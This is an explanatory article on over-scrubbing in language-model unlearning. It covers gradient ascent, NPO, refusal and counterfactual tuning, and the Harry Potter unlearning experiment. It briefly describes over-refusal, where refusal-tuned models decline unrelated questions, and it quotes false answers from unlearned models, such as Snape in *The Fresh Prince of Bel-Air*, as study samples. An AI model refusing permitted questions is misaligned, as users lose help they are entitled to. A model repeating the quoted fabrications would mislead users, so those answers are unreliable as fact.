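# Over-scrubbing in language model unlearning: lost knowledge, hallucination and confusion of fact with fiction

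## What unlearning does to a language model, and what counts as removing too much

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the target may be a person's home address, the text of a novel or instructions for growing a pathogen. Developers usually train the finished model a little more, with an objective that penalises the unwanted material. Over-scrubbing is the error of removing more than was requested. For example, removing a person's address can also remove her profession, the names of her colleagues or the model's ability to answer an ordinary question about where somebody lives.

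### How a model holds what it has learned

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The logits are converted into probabilities by raising the number e to each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The program picks the next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In a simplified example, the text so far is "Stephen King's first published novel is" and the vocabulary contains only three titles. Logits of 5 for *Carrie*, 3 for *Misery* and 1 for *It* would give probabilities of about 87 percent, 12 percent and just under 2 percent.

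The model computes its logits through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A large model has billions of them, and training sets their values. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text and measures the prediction error, or loss, which is high wherever the model gave the actual next token a low probability. It then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it slightly that way. Fine-tuning repeats these steps on a smaller, chosen body of text after the main training has ended. Most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual objective.

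In the toy example, if fine-tuning lowers the logit of *Carrie* from 5 to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probability of *Misery* rises from 12 to 79 percent, so the model becomes confident in a wrong answer. A model that had never seen the fact would probably be less certain. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, tested a model on made-up facts that it could not have seen. At the answer position, its probabilities were far more spread out than for facts it had memorised.

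The weights that raise the logit of *Carrie* as King's first novel also help the model predict his other titles, complete other sentences about first novels, and produce grammatical text. The fact therefore has no separate record that an engineer could find and delete like a row in a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that no one has a clean way to identify, target and delete one contained piece of information in a model's weights. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) observed the effect of this sharing in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*. While they ran unlearning updates on one batch of texts, the prediction error also rose on texts that the updates had not yet reached.

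### Why developers want it, and why they seldom retrain

The earliest demand for unlearning came from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Since about 2016, researchers and policymakers have proposed unlearning as a way to honour such requests in trained models, although Bogen and colleagues note that how the article applies to models is still debated. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) mentions a fine of 15 million euros that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024 and that a court later overturned. Demand from copyright came next, and the same paper describes lawsuits that several newspapers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. Safety researchers want to remove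 knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system.

These motives do not all lead to the same goal. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes away the effect of particular training data, from suppression, which keeps particular content out of the model's outputs. A deletion request under privacy law may concern only the training data, while a safety request concerns the outputs, whatever their origin. Neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other. A model can generate a phone number that was never in its training data by following the general pattern of phone numbers, and a model that no longer outputs a passage may still hold it in its weights.

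The obvious way to remove texts from a model is to delete them from the training data and train a new model from scratch. For a large model this costs so much that Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, call it intractable. It discards all the earlier training, and thousands of people might each ask for a deletion. A developer can instead split the data into shards and train a separate sub-model on each, so that only some of them need retraining after a request. But Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge this scheme rarely practical for language models, because it must be set up before training starts and needs much more storage.

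Retraining survives as a yardstick, and it supplies the field's basic vocabulary:

- The **forget set** is the collection of texts or questions that carry the knowledge to be removed.
- The **retain set** is the collection that carries knowledge the model should keep. Researchers use it in training, in testing or in both.
- The **retrained reference** is a model trained without the forget set, the standard for judging unlearning.

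In its exact form, according to Xu, Du and colleagues, the standard requires the weights after unlearning to follow the same probability distribution as the weights after retraining, across all the randomness of the training process. Matching answers on a finite list of prompts does not meet it. In practice researchers do compare answers, and how well they can do so depends on where the knowledge came from. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two set-ups. In one, researchers fine-tune a model on synthetic material, such as the biographies of invented authors, and then try to remove part of it. They can build a retrained reference with little compute, since they only need to repeat the fine-tuning. In the other, the target is something the model learned in its main training, such as the life of a real person, scattered over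 an unknown number of documents. Building a retrained reference is then usually impractical, so researchers compare the model before and after unlearning instead.

The most important examples in a retain set are those closest to the target. They cover neighbouring knowledge, meaning facts that resemble the target in subject, entity or sentence form but should survive unlearning. Xu, Qu and colleagues found that unlearning damages some retained examples more than others, and that those nearest the forget set suffer most. A retain set of general trivia can therefore make an unlearned model seem less damaged than it is.

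### The families of method

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training on the forget set, raising the model's prediction error instead of lowering it. The objective doesn't specify what the model should produce instead, and the output often degenerates. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a form of gradient ascent in which the update from each example shrinks as the target text becomes unlikely, which slows this degeneration considerably.

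Refusal tuning trains the model on questions about the target paired with replies such as "I don't know". The result is easy to control and recognise. The characteristic side effect is over-refusal, in which the model also declines questions unrelated to the target.

Counterfactual tuning trains the model to replace a fact with an invented one, for instance that Stephen King was born in Beijing. This lets the developer choose what the model outputs, which gradient ascent does not. But Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, argue that such training amounts to teaching the model to produce falsehoods, and they report hallucination spillover, a rise in false answers on subjects unrelated to the target. They also measure the general damage by "retain cost", the accuracy lost on the retain set divided by the accuracy lost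 on the forget set.

Relabelling with generic predictions trains a model on targets that the model itself produces. Eldan and Russinovich introduced the method in 2023, in an experiment on the Harry Potter books. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, explain it with the example of the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. The original model continues "Paul Marston was born in", and its probabilities for each next token become the training targets for "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in". The trained model then makes the guesses about Wattenbach that it would make about a little-known person. The other names in the document stay unchanged and should keep their associations.

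The borders between these families vary from paper to paper. For example, *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) counts fine-tuning on refusals as a form of relabelling. Many methods also add a term to the objective that trains on the retain set at the same time, which protects only what the retain set covers.

By default, all four update the whole network. Localized edits are meant to change only part of it. One such method, PISCES, finds the directions in the weights that belong to a concept and edits only those. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that decomposes a model's internal activity into separate features. Xu, Du and colleagues report that PISCES spared other knowledge better than the methods its developers compared it with, provided that the autoencoder finds features that isolate the concept. *LLM unbranding* (2026) adds that localized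 editing often struggles when the forget set is large and its content is widely distributed.

Output filters and system prompts don't change the model's weights. An output filter blocks replies that contain forbidden content, and a system prompt, hidden text that the developer places before the user's, can instruct the model to avoid a topic. Neither can erase neighbouring knowledge, because everything is still there once the filter or prompt is removed. They can still withhold too much, as when a filter against *Carrie* blocks mentions of every woman with that name. They also fail a strict demand for removal, since a filter has to detect Spiderman to block him, as Bogen and colleagues point out, so the system as a whole still contains the information.

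### What over-scrubbing looks like

In an invented case, Marta Oduya, a cellist in the Halden Quartet, asks a developer to remove her street address from a model. The developer fine-tunes the model on a few hundred questions and answers about where she lives, and the model no longer gives the address. The fine-tuning could also cause four kinds of damage.

Entity erasure occurs when unlearning is meant to remove only some facts about a person or thing but removes all knowledge of it, or knowledge of the entities linked to it. For example, the model can no longer say that Oduya is a musician, or it can't name the other three members of the quartet.

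A language model hallucinates when it confidently states something false. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered where Oduya studied, but now it names a conservatory she never attended. If it also begins to invent birthplaces for chemists, the hallucination has spread to an unrelated subject.

A model confuses fact with fiction when it presents a fictional thing as real, a real thing as fictional, or an invented work as an existing one. It might describe the Halden Quartet as a band from a detective novel, or recommend a biography of Oduya that no one has written.

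Unlearning can damage a model's handling of sentences that have nothing to do with the subject being removed. A user might ask "Where does the postman in this story live?" and get a refusal or gibberish because the forget set was full of questions with the same structure. The unlearning objective does not usually distinguish the words that carry the target information from the words around them. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes general collapse to this, because the penalty also falls on common words such as "when" and "did", and the model stops relying on them.

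Hallucination is the hardest effect to fit to the definition. An invented answer about the quartet is plainly damage, since the request didn't cover the quartet. An invented answer about the address is harder to classify. Liu, Zhang and colleagues include not fabricating facts about the target among the criteria for success, but counterfactual tuning is meant to produce a fabricated address. Gentler training does not necessarily prevent invention either. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which aggressive unlearning makes the model less useful, while cautious unlearning leaves it fluently inventing new details to replace what was removed.

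### Other names, and the opposite error

The term "scrubbing" predates unlearning in chatbots. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) used it for a procedure that removes information from a network's weights, and showed that the procedure destroyed the filters specific to images of the digit five. Papers on language models call removing too much over-unlearning, over-forgetting or excessive forgetting. Some use the broader terms collateral damage and catastrophic forgetting. Catastrophic forgetting covers any loss of old abilities through new training.

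Over-unlearning more commonly means forgetting that spreads beyond the forget set, but Liu, Lou and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for excessive forgetting of the forget set itself. In their runs, the model's prediction error on the target texts kept rising until it exceeded that of the retrained reference, a model that had never read those texts. Such abnormal behaviour can itself reveal that the texts were once in the training data.

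Under-forgetting is the opposite error, in which the target knowledge can still be extracted from the model. Both errors can occur in the same model at once, although Qu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Frontier of Data Erasure*, treat them as opposing risks to balance. A model memorises some texts deeply and others barely, so Liu, Lou and colleagues argue that unlearning them all with equal strength removes too much of some and too little of others.

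### How the request draws the line

Measuring whether a model has lost too much requires first specifying what it was supposed to lose. Suppose a model no longer outputs the fact that Stephen King wrote *Misery*. This is a success if the request was to forget King, but it is entity erasure if the request was to forget the title of his first novel.

A request to unlearn one fact covers the least. Xu, Qu and colleagues observe that in the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*" only the last word is the target, and the rest is language the model should keep. A request to unlearn a person covers more, but documents about that person can still contain facts the model should keep. For example, Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, and a text about him may mention that Rantzau lies in Holstein. Under the rule that Liu, Zhang and colleagues set, the model must forget where Wattenbach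 was born but still know where Rantzau is.

Books are harder, because "forget this book" has at least two meanings. United States copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts or ideas, so a model that forgets only what copyright protects should stop reciting the text but may still summarise the plot, name the characters and discuss the film. A developer who wants to remove every trace of the story must also decide what to do about reviews, parodies and other books about wizards. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the problem with Spiderman. Deleting only the copyrighted pictures would remove too little, since photographs of people in Halloween costumes would remain, while deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove Spiderman but wreck the model.

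Someone also has to turn the request into a forget set, and the requester seldom knows which documents, quotations and near-copies taught the model the passage. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied this step for songs and books. Forget sets collected by matching words or exact strings often suppressed the passage only weakly. When the texts were selected with knowledge of the final test, the passage was suppressed almost completely, but the model also performed worse on content that nobody had asked it to forget.

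## Why training against a text can remove more than its facts

Even a forget set that contains exactly the right documents consists mostly of ordinary language, and gradient ascent penalises every word of it. How far the damage spreads depends on what an update does to the penalised token and how many weights that token shares with other texts.

### One step against one token

Let y be the token that comes next in a training text, and p(y) the probability that the model gives it. The loss at that position is

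−log p(y),

where log is the natural logarithm. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of any token k is

p(k) − 1[k = y],

where 1[k = y] equals 1 if k is the token y and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training moves each logit against this derivative, which raises the logit of y. Gradient ascent moves each logit along it. With a step size of η, the logit of y falls by η(1 − p(y)), and the logit of every other token k rises by ηp(k). In a real model the program changes the weights and the logits follow, so these formulas describe an idealised case in which one position can move alone.

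Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, discuss the sentence "Harry Potter's two best friends are", for which the model Llama-2-7B gives almost all its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Suppose that "Ron" has a probability of 0.90 and "Hermione" 0.09, with the last 0.01 spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary, and that the text to be unlearned continues with "Ron". Ten ascent steps with η = 1, acting directly on the logits, give these values:

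| Steps taken | Ron | Hermione | All other tokens | Next fall in Ron's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 88.2% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 68.5% | 29.8% | 1.6% | 0.31 |
| 7 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 1.7% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 99.4% | 0.2% | 1.00 |

The first step does little because it lowers the score for "Ron" in proportion to 1 − 0.90, which is only 0.10. The steps get larger as the model becomes less confident, but by then "Hermione" has gained most of the probability that "Ron" lost. Eldan and Russinovich raised both objections. Lowering "Ron" far enough takes very many steps, and "Hermione" then becomes the most likely token, so a user would get another correct answer from the same books. The tokens that a model never trained on the books might have produced end up less likely than they were at the start.

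If only the target's logit moved, as in the example of *Carrie* and *Misery*, the target's probability could fall to zero without changing the relative odds of the other tokens. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) calculates that the runner-up would then end with its old probability divided by one minus the target's old probability. For "Hermione" that is 0.09/0.10, or 90 percent. In the full formula, the runner-up's logit also rises more than any other, so its probability goes above 90 percent. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) includes a guarantee that the most confident alternative gains probability when a training step penalises a token in this way, and finds that the gain is larger when the penalised token is already unlikely. This is called the squeezing effect. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) measured it in language models and found that gradient ascent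 and NPO both first moved probability to likely rephrasings of the target answer.

### No point at which the update stops

As p(y) approaches zero, −log p(y) grows without limit, so gradient ascent can always raise the loss further. The loss is about 5.7 in the last row of the table, 13.8 when the token's probability is one in a million, and 27.6 when it is one in a trillion. The push doesn't fade either, since 1 − p(y) approaches 1. In the example, each update after the model has lost "Ron" pushes about ten times as hard as the first update did.

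Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. The model's general performance soon fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Its resemblance to the retrained reference model improved briefly, then collapsed. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the authors, the best stopping point was the sixth update. The best stopping point varied from case to case, and Zhang and colleagues could find no pattern. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) likewise reports that prediction error on retained texts exploded within tens of steps.

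Gradient ascent can work if it stops very early. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a single ascent step unlearns a training example in linear models and small two-layer networks. Intuitively, memorisation made the loss on that example too low, and one step corrects this. These models are much simpler than a chatbot, but the result suggests that much of the harm comes from taking further steps.

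### Most of a text is not about its subject

Eldan and Russinovich use an example to explain why penalising every word of a text backfires. Harry Potter goes up to someone and says "Hello. My name is", and the next word is "Harry". A model that had never read the novels could predict it too, because the sentence has just named the speaker. Penalising "Harry" here therefore weakens the model's understanding of "my name is" and does little to its knowledge of the plot. They argue that predicting most tokens in a text likewise takes a general understanding of language. The retrained reference would still have that understanding, so each such penalty moves the model away from the reference it is supposed to approach.

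Eldan and Russinovich offer this as an intuition for their poor results with a negated loss, but the derivative only partly supports it. If grammar makes a word 99 percent certain, the derivative starts at just 0.01 in size. It is much larger where the context narrows the choice without settling it, as it often does for a name, a verb or a preposition. Xu and colleagues compared predictions before and after unlearning and found the largest shifts at the tokens that carry the fact, with substantially smaller shifts elsewhere. But they also found that fact-bearing tokens usually make up a small fraction of an answer, so small shifts can accumulate across many more positions. Experiments on common words and sentence forms can test whether these shifts add up to damage that a user would notice.

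### How an update reaches other texts

Gradients give an estimate of how much an update against one text harms another through the weights they share. The gradient of a loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each weight. Write F for the gradient of the loss on the forget set and R for the gradient on a retained text. An ascent step adds ηF to the weights. When the step is small, the loss on the retained text changes by approximately

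η(R · F).

The dot product R · F multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the loss on the retained text rises, which means the model gets worse at predicting that text.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient F of the text to be forgotten is (3, 1), and the step size η is 0.01. A retained text with gradient (2, 1) has a dot product of 7 with F, so its loss rises by about 0.07. The loss on a text with gradient (−1, 3) stays about the same because the dot product is zero, and the loss on a text with gradient (−2, −1) falls by about 0.07. In a language model, the questions "Where does Marta Oduya live?" and "Where does Marta Oduya teach?" share a name and a sentence form. Their gradients probably point in similar directions, in which case forgetting the first answer also damages the second.

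Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, prove that a small update leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged, to a first approximation, only if the update is at right angles to the gradient of each example's loss. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so the angle has to take that rescaling into account. Zhou and colleagues propose removing the part of each update that fails this condition.

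Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* by calculating the dot products throughout a gradient ascent run of about 60 steps, with Llama-2-7B on TOFU. The values for the data the model should have kept closely followed those for the forget set in both scale and trend, so by this measure the model lost about as much outside the target as within it. Most of the harm occurred between steps 20 and 40, and the layers nearest the input were affected more than the middle and deep ones.

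Wang and colleagues blame a factor of 1/p(y) in the gradient, which becomes very large as the token becomes unlikely. But the derivative of p(y) with respect to its own logit is p(y)(1 − p(y)), so the factor cancels at the logit, and the push levels off at 1, as it does in the table. However, removing the same amount of probability takes more movement as the token becomes less likely. Late in a run, the weights keep moving at full speed to suppress an answer that the model would almost never give. When Wang and colleagues weighted each token's term by a power of its own probability, the harm to other data became considerably smaller than the effect on the target.

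### Which retained examples suffer most

The dot product compares the model with its own earlier state. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, instead ask how much worse the model becomes than the retrained reference. They start with linear regression, in which each example is a list of numbers, or features, and the model predicts a value by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up. A developer tries to remove one example, f, with T steps of gradient ascent on its squared error. For a retained example q in a large dataset, the expected extra error compared with retraining is approximately

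(q · f)² × c × σ², where c = [((1 + 2η|f|²)^T − 1) / |f|²]².

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data and |f| is the length of f. The factor c is the same for every retained example, so only the overlap q · f determines which of them are harmed. In the proof, each ascent step multiplies the error on f by 1 + 2η|f|² and shifts the error on q by 2η(q · f) times the current error on f.

If all examples have length 1 and η is 0.05, the error on f grows by 10 percent a step, and c is about 2.5 after ten steps. A retained example with an overlap of 0.9 then has an extra error of about 2.1σ². With an overlap of 0.1, the extra error is 81 times smaller. Ten more steps raise c to about 33. This exponential growth is specific to squared error, where the push increases with the error itself. In a language model, the push on a token's logit never exceeds η, so the growth rate doesn't carry over,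 but the dependence on overlap is more likely to.

Dolgova and Stich also analyse a method that gives the forget examples random labels, in a two-class classifier. The method trains on the whole retain set at the same time, which is the usual protection. In the long run, the model agrees with the retrained reference on the retained examples, but it can still disagree on new examples nearby. This is because training on the retain set does not correct how the model treats the part of a new example that lies along the forget examples. If language models behave similarly, a developer could see a perfect score on the retain set while the model answers follow-up questions just outside it incorrectly.

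Their experiments are on images. One used gradient ascent to make a classifier for small photographs in 100 categories forget half of its training pictures of couches. Its accuracy on test pictures of all kinds was 69.6 percent, close to the 72.1 percent of a retrained model, but the gap was much wider for couches. The classifier scored 31.0 percent against 49.6 on test pictures of couches, and 66.6 percent against 99.7 on the couch training pictures it was supposed to retain.

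Xu and colleagues found that unlearning in language models does the most damage near the forget set, which fits this theory. They measured nearness in the model's internal representations, and damage by how much the wording of an answer changed. But they compared the unlearned model with the original one, so some of what they counted as damage may be change that retraining without the forget set would also have produced.

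### What NPO bounds, and what it leaves exposed

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to slow the collapse. Let π be the probability that the current model gives to the whole target answer, π_ref the probability that it gave before unlearning, and β a positive constant that the developer chooses. The loss for each forget example is

(2/β) log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β).

Training lowers this loss, which cannot fall below zero however unlikely the answer becomes. The corresponding quantity for gradient ascent, log π, can fall forever. The gradient of the NPO loss equals the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

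W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β).

At the start, π equals π_ref and W is 1, so the first NPO step is the same as a step of gradient ascent. Once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, W is about 0.02 for β = 1, which makes the update about a fiftieth of what gradient ascent would apply. For β = 0.1, W is still about 0.77, and π/π_ref would have to drop to roughly 10^−20 for W to reach 0.02. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Two experiments that both report using NPO may therefore have weakened the updates by very different amounts if their β values differed.

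Zhang and colleagues prove how much NPO slows the weights' movement away from their original values in logistic regression, a simple classifier, when the forget examples barely overlap with one another. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Between step 100 and step 10,000, it grows a hundredfold under gradient ascent and roughly doubles under NPO, ignoring constants. NPO bounds the loss but not this distance, so training for long enough still moves the weights too far.

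The weight W is also a single number for each forget example. It scales down the update without changing its direction, so training still damages a neighbouring text whose gradient points the same way as the target's. It also doesn't separate facts from grammar. In a twenty-token answer, a ratio of 0.01 gives the same W whether one name has become a hundred times less likely or every token, including "was" and "in", has lost about a fifth of its probability. The probability removed from the target can also move to similar text. In the experiments in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, rephrasings of the target stayed likely throughout NPO training, whereas gradient ascent eventually wrecked the model and made the rephrasings unlikely too.

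Adding a retain term prevents some of this damage. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the term's weight from 0 to 2 improved the model's general performance and, to their surprise, made it more closely resemble the retrained reference model on the forget set. They suspect that the retain term preserves sentence templates while NPO removes the specific facts inside them.

Results from Xu and colleagues on RWKU, a benchmark about real people, give a rough measure of the difference between the methods. They used Llama-3-8B and scored answers by their overlap with the correct ones. Gradient ascent, in a run that stopped well short of collapse, reduced the score on the target from 76.9 to 68.4 and on neighbouring knowledge from 87.6 to 79.8. NPO reduced them to 31.5 and 72.1. Calculated from these scores, the loss of neighbouring knowledge for each point forgotten was about 0.92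 points for gradient ascent and 0.34 for NPO. NPO still reduced the neighbouring score about twice as much overall, because it forgot far more of the target.

### Where the first-order account fails

The rule that the retain loss changes by η(R · F) holds for one small step. The next term in the approximation depends on curvature, meaning how the gradient changes as the weights move, and it grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved. A hundred equal steps in one direction multiply the first-order change by 100 and the curvature term by 10,000. The gradients also change direction during training, so a text that was safe to train against at the first step may not be by the fiftieth.

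The first step can even look beneficial. If training has reached an exact minimum of the loss over all the data, the gradients of the forget set and the retain set cancel, so an ascent step on the forget set lowers the total loss on the retain set. Language models don't reach such a minimum, but the first step can also hide the harm in Dolgova and Stich's linear regression. There, the first-order change averages out to almost nothing in a large dataset, and the extra error comes from the squared term. A developer who tested only the first step would find nothing wrong. Zhou and colleagues' guarantee is local for the same reason. Their correction removes the first-order harm, but the remaining drift stays small only while the steps are small.

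A retain term doesn't necessarily keep the model close to the retrained reference over a long training run either. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) analyses logistic regression with simultaneous ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set. In the limit where the penalty on large weights vanishes, the model trained on all the data is arbitrarily close to the retrained reference before unlearning, but the combined procedure moves it infinitely far away. The divergence can begin within a few steps.

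## What a released model said after forgetting Harry Potter

The evidence that unlearning can blur fact and fiction begins with a 2023 experiment by Eldan and Russinovich, two researchers at Microsoft. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, to forget the Harry Potter novels, using a method that avoided gradient ascent. This took about one GPU-hour, compared with the more than 184,000 that Meta had used to train the model. The researchers then published the weights and invited others to look for surviving traces of the books. Outsiders found some and also collected many fluent false answers.

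### How the method relabels the books

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to know what a model that had never read the Harry Potter books would have predicted for each token in them. They call this the generic prediction. No such model existed, so they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined the results.

The first way starts by training the original model further on the target text, which makes it more inclined to bring up the books. This "reinforced model" completes even the vague prompt "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. A token whose logit rises during the extra training probably has something to do with the novels. If v stands for the list of logits at one position, the estimate is

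v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline).

The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the formula lowers only those tokens whose logits rose. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. With invented logits for the sentence "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw", the calculation looks like this:

| Next token | Baseline | Reinforced | Generic |
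|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10.0 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Hermione | 9.5 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| the | 8.0 | 7.8 | 8.0 |

"The" now has the highest value and becomes the training label. The formula fails if the reinforced model has learned that this scene continues with Hermione. The reinforced model's logit for "Ron" may then fall slightly, and the formula would leave "Ron" at 10.0 and push only "Hermione" down. The formula also does little where the original model already gave one continuation a very high probability. Used alone, it had no effect on prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

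The second way uses a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, each with a generic substitute. Eldan and Russinovich built it by giving random passages to GPT-4, a larger model from OpenAI, and asking it for the expressions and substitutes. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Harry became "Jon". A program swapped the substitutes into the text, and the original model predicted each next token of the altered version. The model favours "magic" after "Harry Potter studies", but it might favour "art" if the phrase has an ordinary name instead.

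In the combined method, the predictions on the altered text replace v_baseline in the formula, and the token with the highest result becomes the label. The model then trains on the original text with these labels. In one published passage, after the names Hermione and Ron, the model learns to predict "Jack" where the book has "Harry". A few lines later, where the characters direct their "wands", the label is "gaze".

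Substitution would give the last word of "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" the label "Jon", so the model would learn that people introduce themselves by someone else's name. Gradient ascent damages the same phrase by penalising the correct name. Eldan and Russinovich saw inconsistent completions and added two patches. The loss ignores every appearance of a dictionary term after the first in a block of text, and the program lowers the logits of substitutes for terms that have already appeared. Both patches work only within a single 512-token block and only for terms in the dictionary.

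### What the scores could detect

Eldan and Russinovich tracked the model's familiarity with the books and its results on seven general benchmarks. These included ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a short description.

| Fine-tuning steps | Familiarity | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
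| 20 | 0.040 | 0.431 | 0.569 |
| 40 | 0.020 | 0.420 | 0.565 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 0.417 | 0.562 |
| 80 | 0.007 | 0.416 | 0.560 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.416 | 0.559 |
| 120 | 0.007 | 0.414 | 0.557 |

After 120 steps, all seven benchmark scores were lower than at the start, though none had fallen by more than 2.6 percentage points. The first 20 steps removed 86 percent of the model's familiarity with Harry Potter and lowered its ARC-Challenge score by 0.9 points. The next 100 steps removed most of the remaining familiarity and lowered the score by another 1.7 points, a much larger drop relative to the amount of familiarity removed.

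The familiarity score comes from 300 prompts based on passages from the novels. GPT-4 graded each completion, giving full weight to a detail unique to the books and a fifth of that to a typical theme, such as wizards, that the prompt had not suggested. A completion that reveals nothing about the books scores zero, whether it invents an answer or admits ignorance. A score of 0.007 shows that the model seldom produced recognisable Potter material, but not what it produced instead. The seven benchmarks don't show this either, since none of them tests knowledge of novels and their authors.

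The low score did not fully replicate either. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 0.09 for the released model, 77 percent below the original model's. Eldan and Russinovich's figures imply a 98 percent drop. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the two teams may have used different versions of the GPT-4 grader.

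### Fiction made real, fiction misplaced and works invented

Eldan and Russinovich printed answers from the original and the unlearned model next to each other. Three of them illustrate different ways of confusing fact with fiction:

| Kind of confusion | Prompt | Original model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction made real | Who is Harry Potter? | The hero of J.K. Rowling's fantasy novels | A British actor, writer and director |
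| Misplaced fiction | The major characters from Harry Potter include Snape and … | Harry Potter himself | Snape is a character from the 1990s television show *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* |
| Invented work | Name some famous fictional schools | Hogwarts, from the Harry Potter series | Hogwarts, from the "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough |

The first answer describes a fictional character as a living person. Qu and colleagues asked the released model the same question and got a longer version, in which the actor is best known for *The Inbetweeners* and *Cuckoo*. Both are real British comedies, which makes the false biography more believable. The method makes this kind of error likely because it weakens the link between the name and magic. Without that link, the name is an ordinary English one, so the model writes the sort of biography it would write for an unfamiliar Englishman.

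The model sometimes moved fictional material to a different work. It placed Snape in *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* even though the prompt named Harry Potter as the source, and so made a false statement about a real programme that nobody had asked it to forget. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) records a similar case. Its prompt described a sport played on broomsticks, with hoops and a small golden winged ball, and asked for the sport's name. The model answered "Quaffle", which in the novels is one of the balls used in Quidditch, and placed the sport in Terry Pratchett's *Discworld* books, where it said players ride a "quaffleboard". Alkhatib and colleagues credit the model with recovering the rules of Quidditch, but their prompt had already supplied those details. The word "Quaffle" is better evidence that the model retained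 something from the novels.

Invented works are the most common kind of error in the answers that Qu and colleagues published. When they asked how various characters were related, the model placed the characters in a "Harry Snow" series, a "Harry R. Potter" series and a "Harry Ransom" series, each with a named author. It credited the last to Barry Eisler, a real thriller writer, and described Sirius Black as a former CIA operative. All three titles keep the name Harry, but only one keeps Potter, and the story changes. This is consistent with a method that aims to cut the links between the names in the books but leaves the names in the text.

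Some answers got facts about the real series wrong. When asked whether Rowling had written the Harry Potter books, the model replied that Michael Morpurgo, a British children's author, had written them. When asked who wrote the series, it replied that no such series existed and that Rowling was the author of the "Harry Hole" books, which are in fact crime novels by Jo Nesbø. The two answers contradict each other about whether the Harry Potter series exists.

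Adam Shostack found garbled words as well as wrong attributions. In *The Boy Who Survived* (Shostack, 2024), he asked about "he who shall not be named", and the model described Voldemar Grunther, whom it called a character in the video game series *The Elder Scrolls*. The first name is two letters away from Voldemort, and web searches for the full name returned nothing. The model defined "mudblood", an insult in the novels, as a low-level player in *Final Fantasy XIV*, also called a "mudie" or "mudbunny". Shostack twice asked what a muggle was and told the model not to make anything up. One reply referred him to the "Harry Harris" series by Jasper Fforde, and the other gave roughly the right meaning but credited the Harry Potter books to Pratchett. Fforde is a real novelist, though Shostack at first thought the model had invented him.

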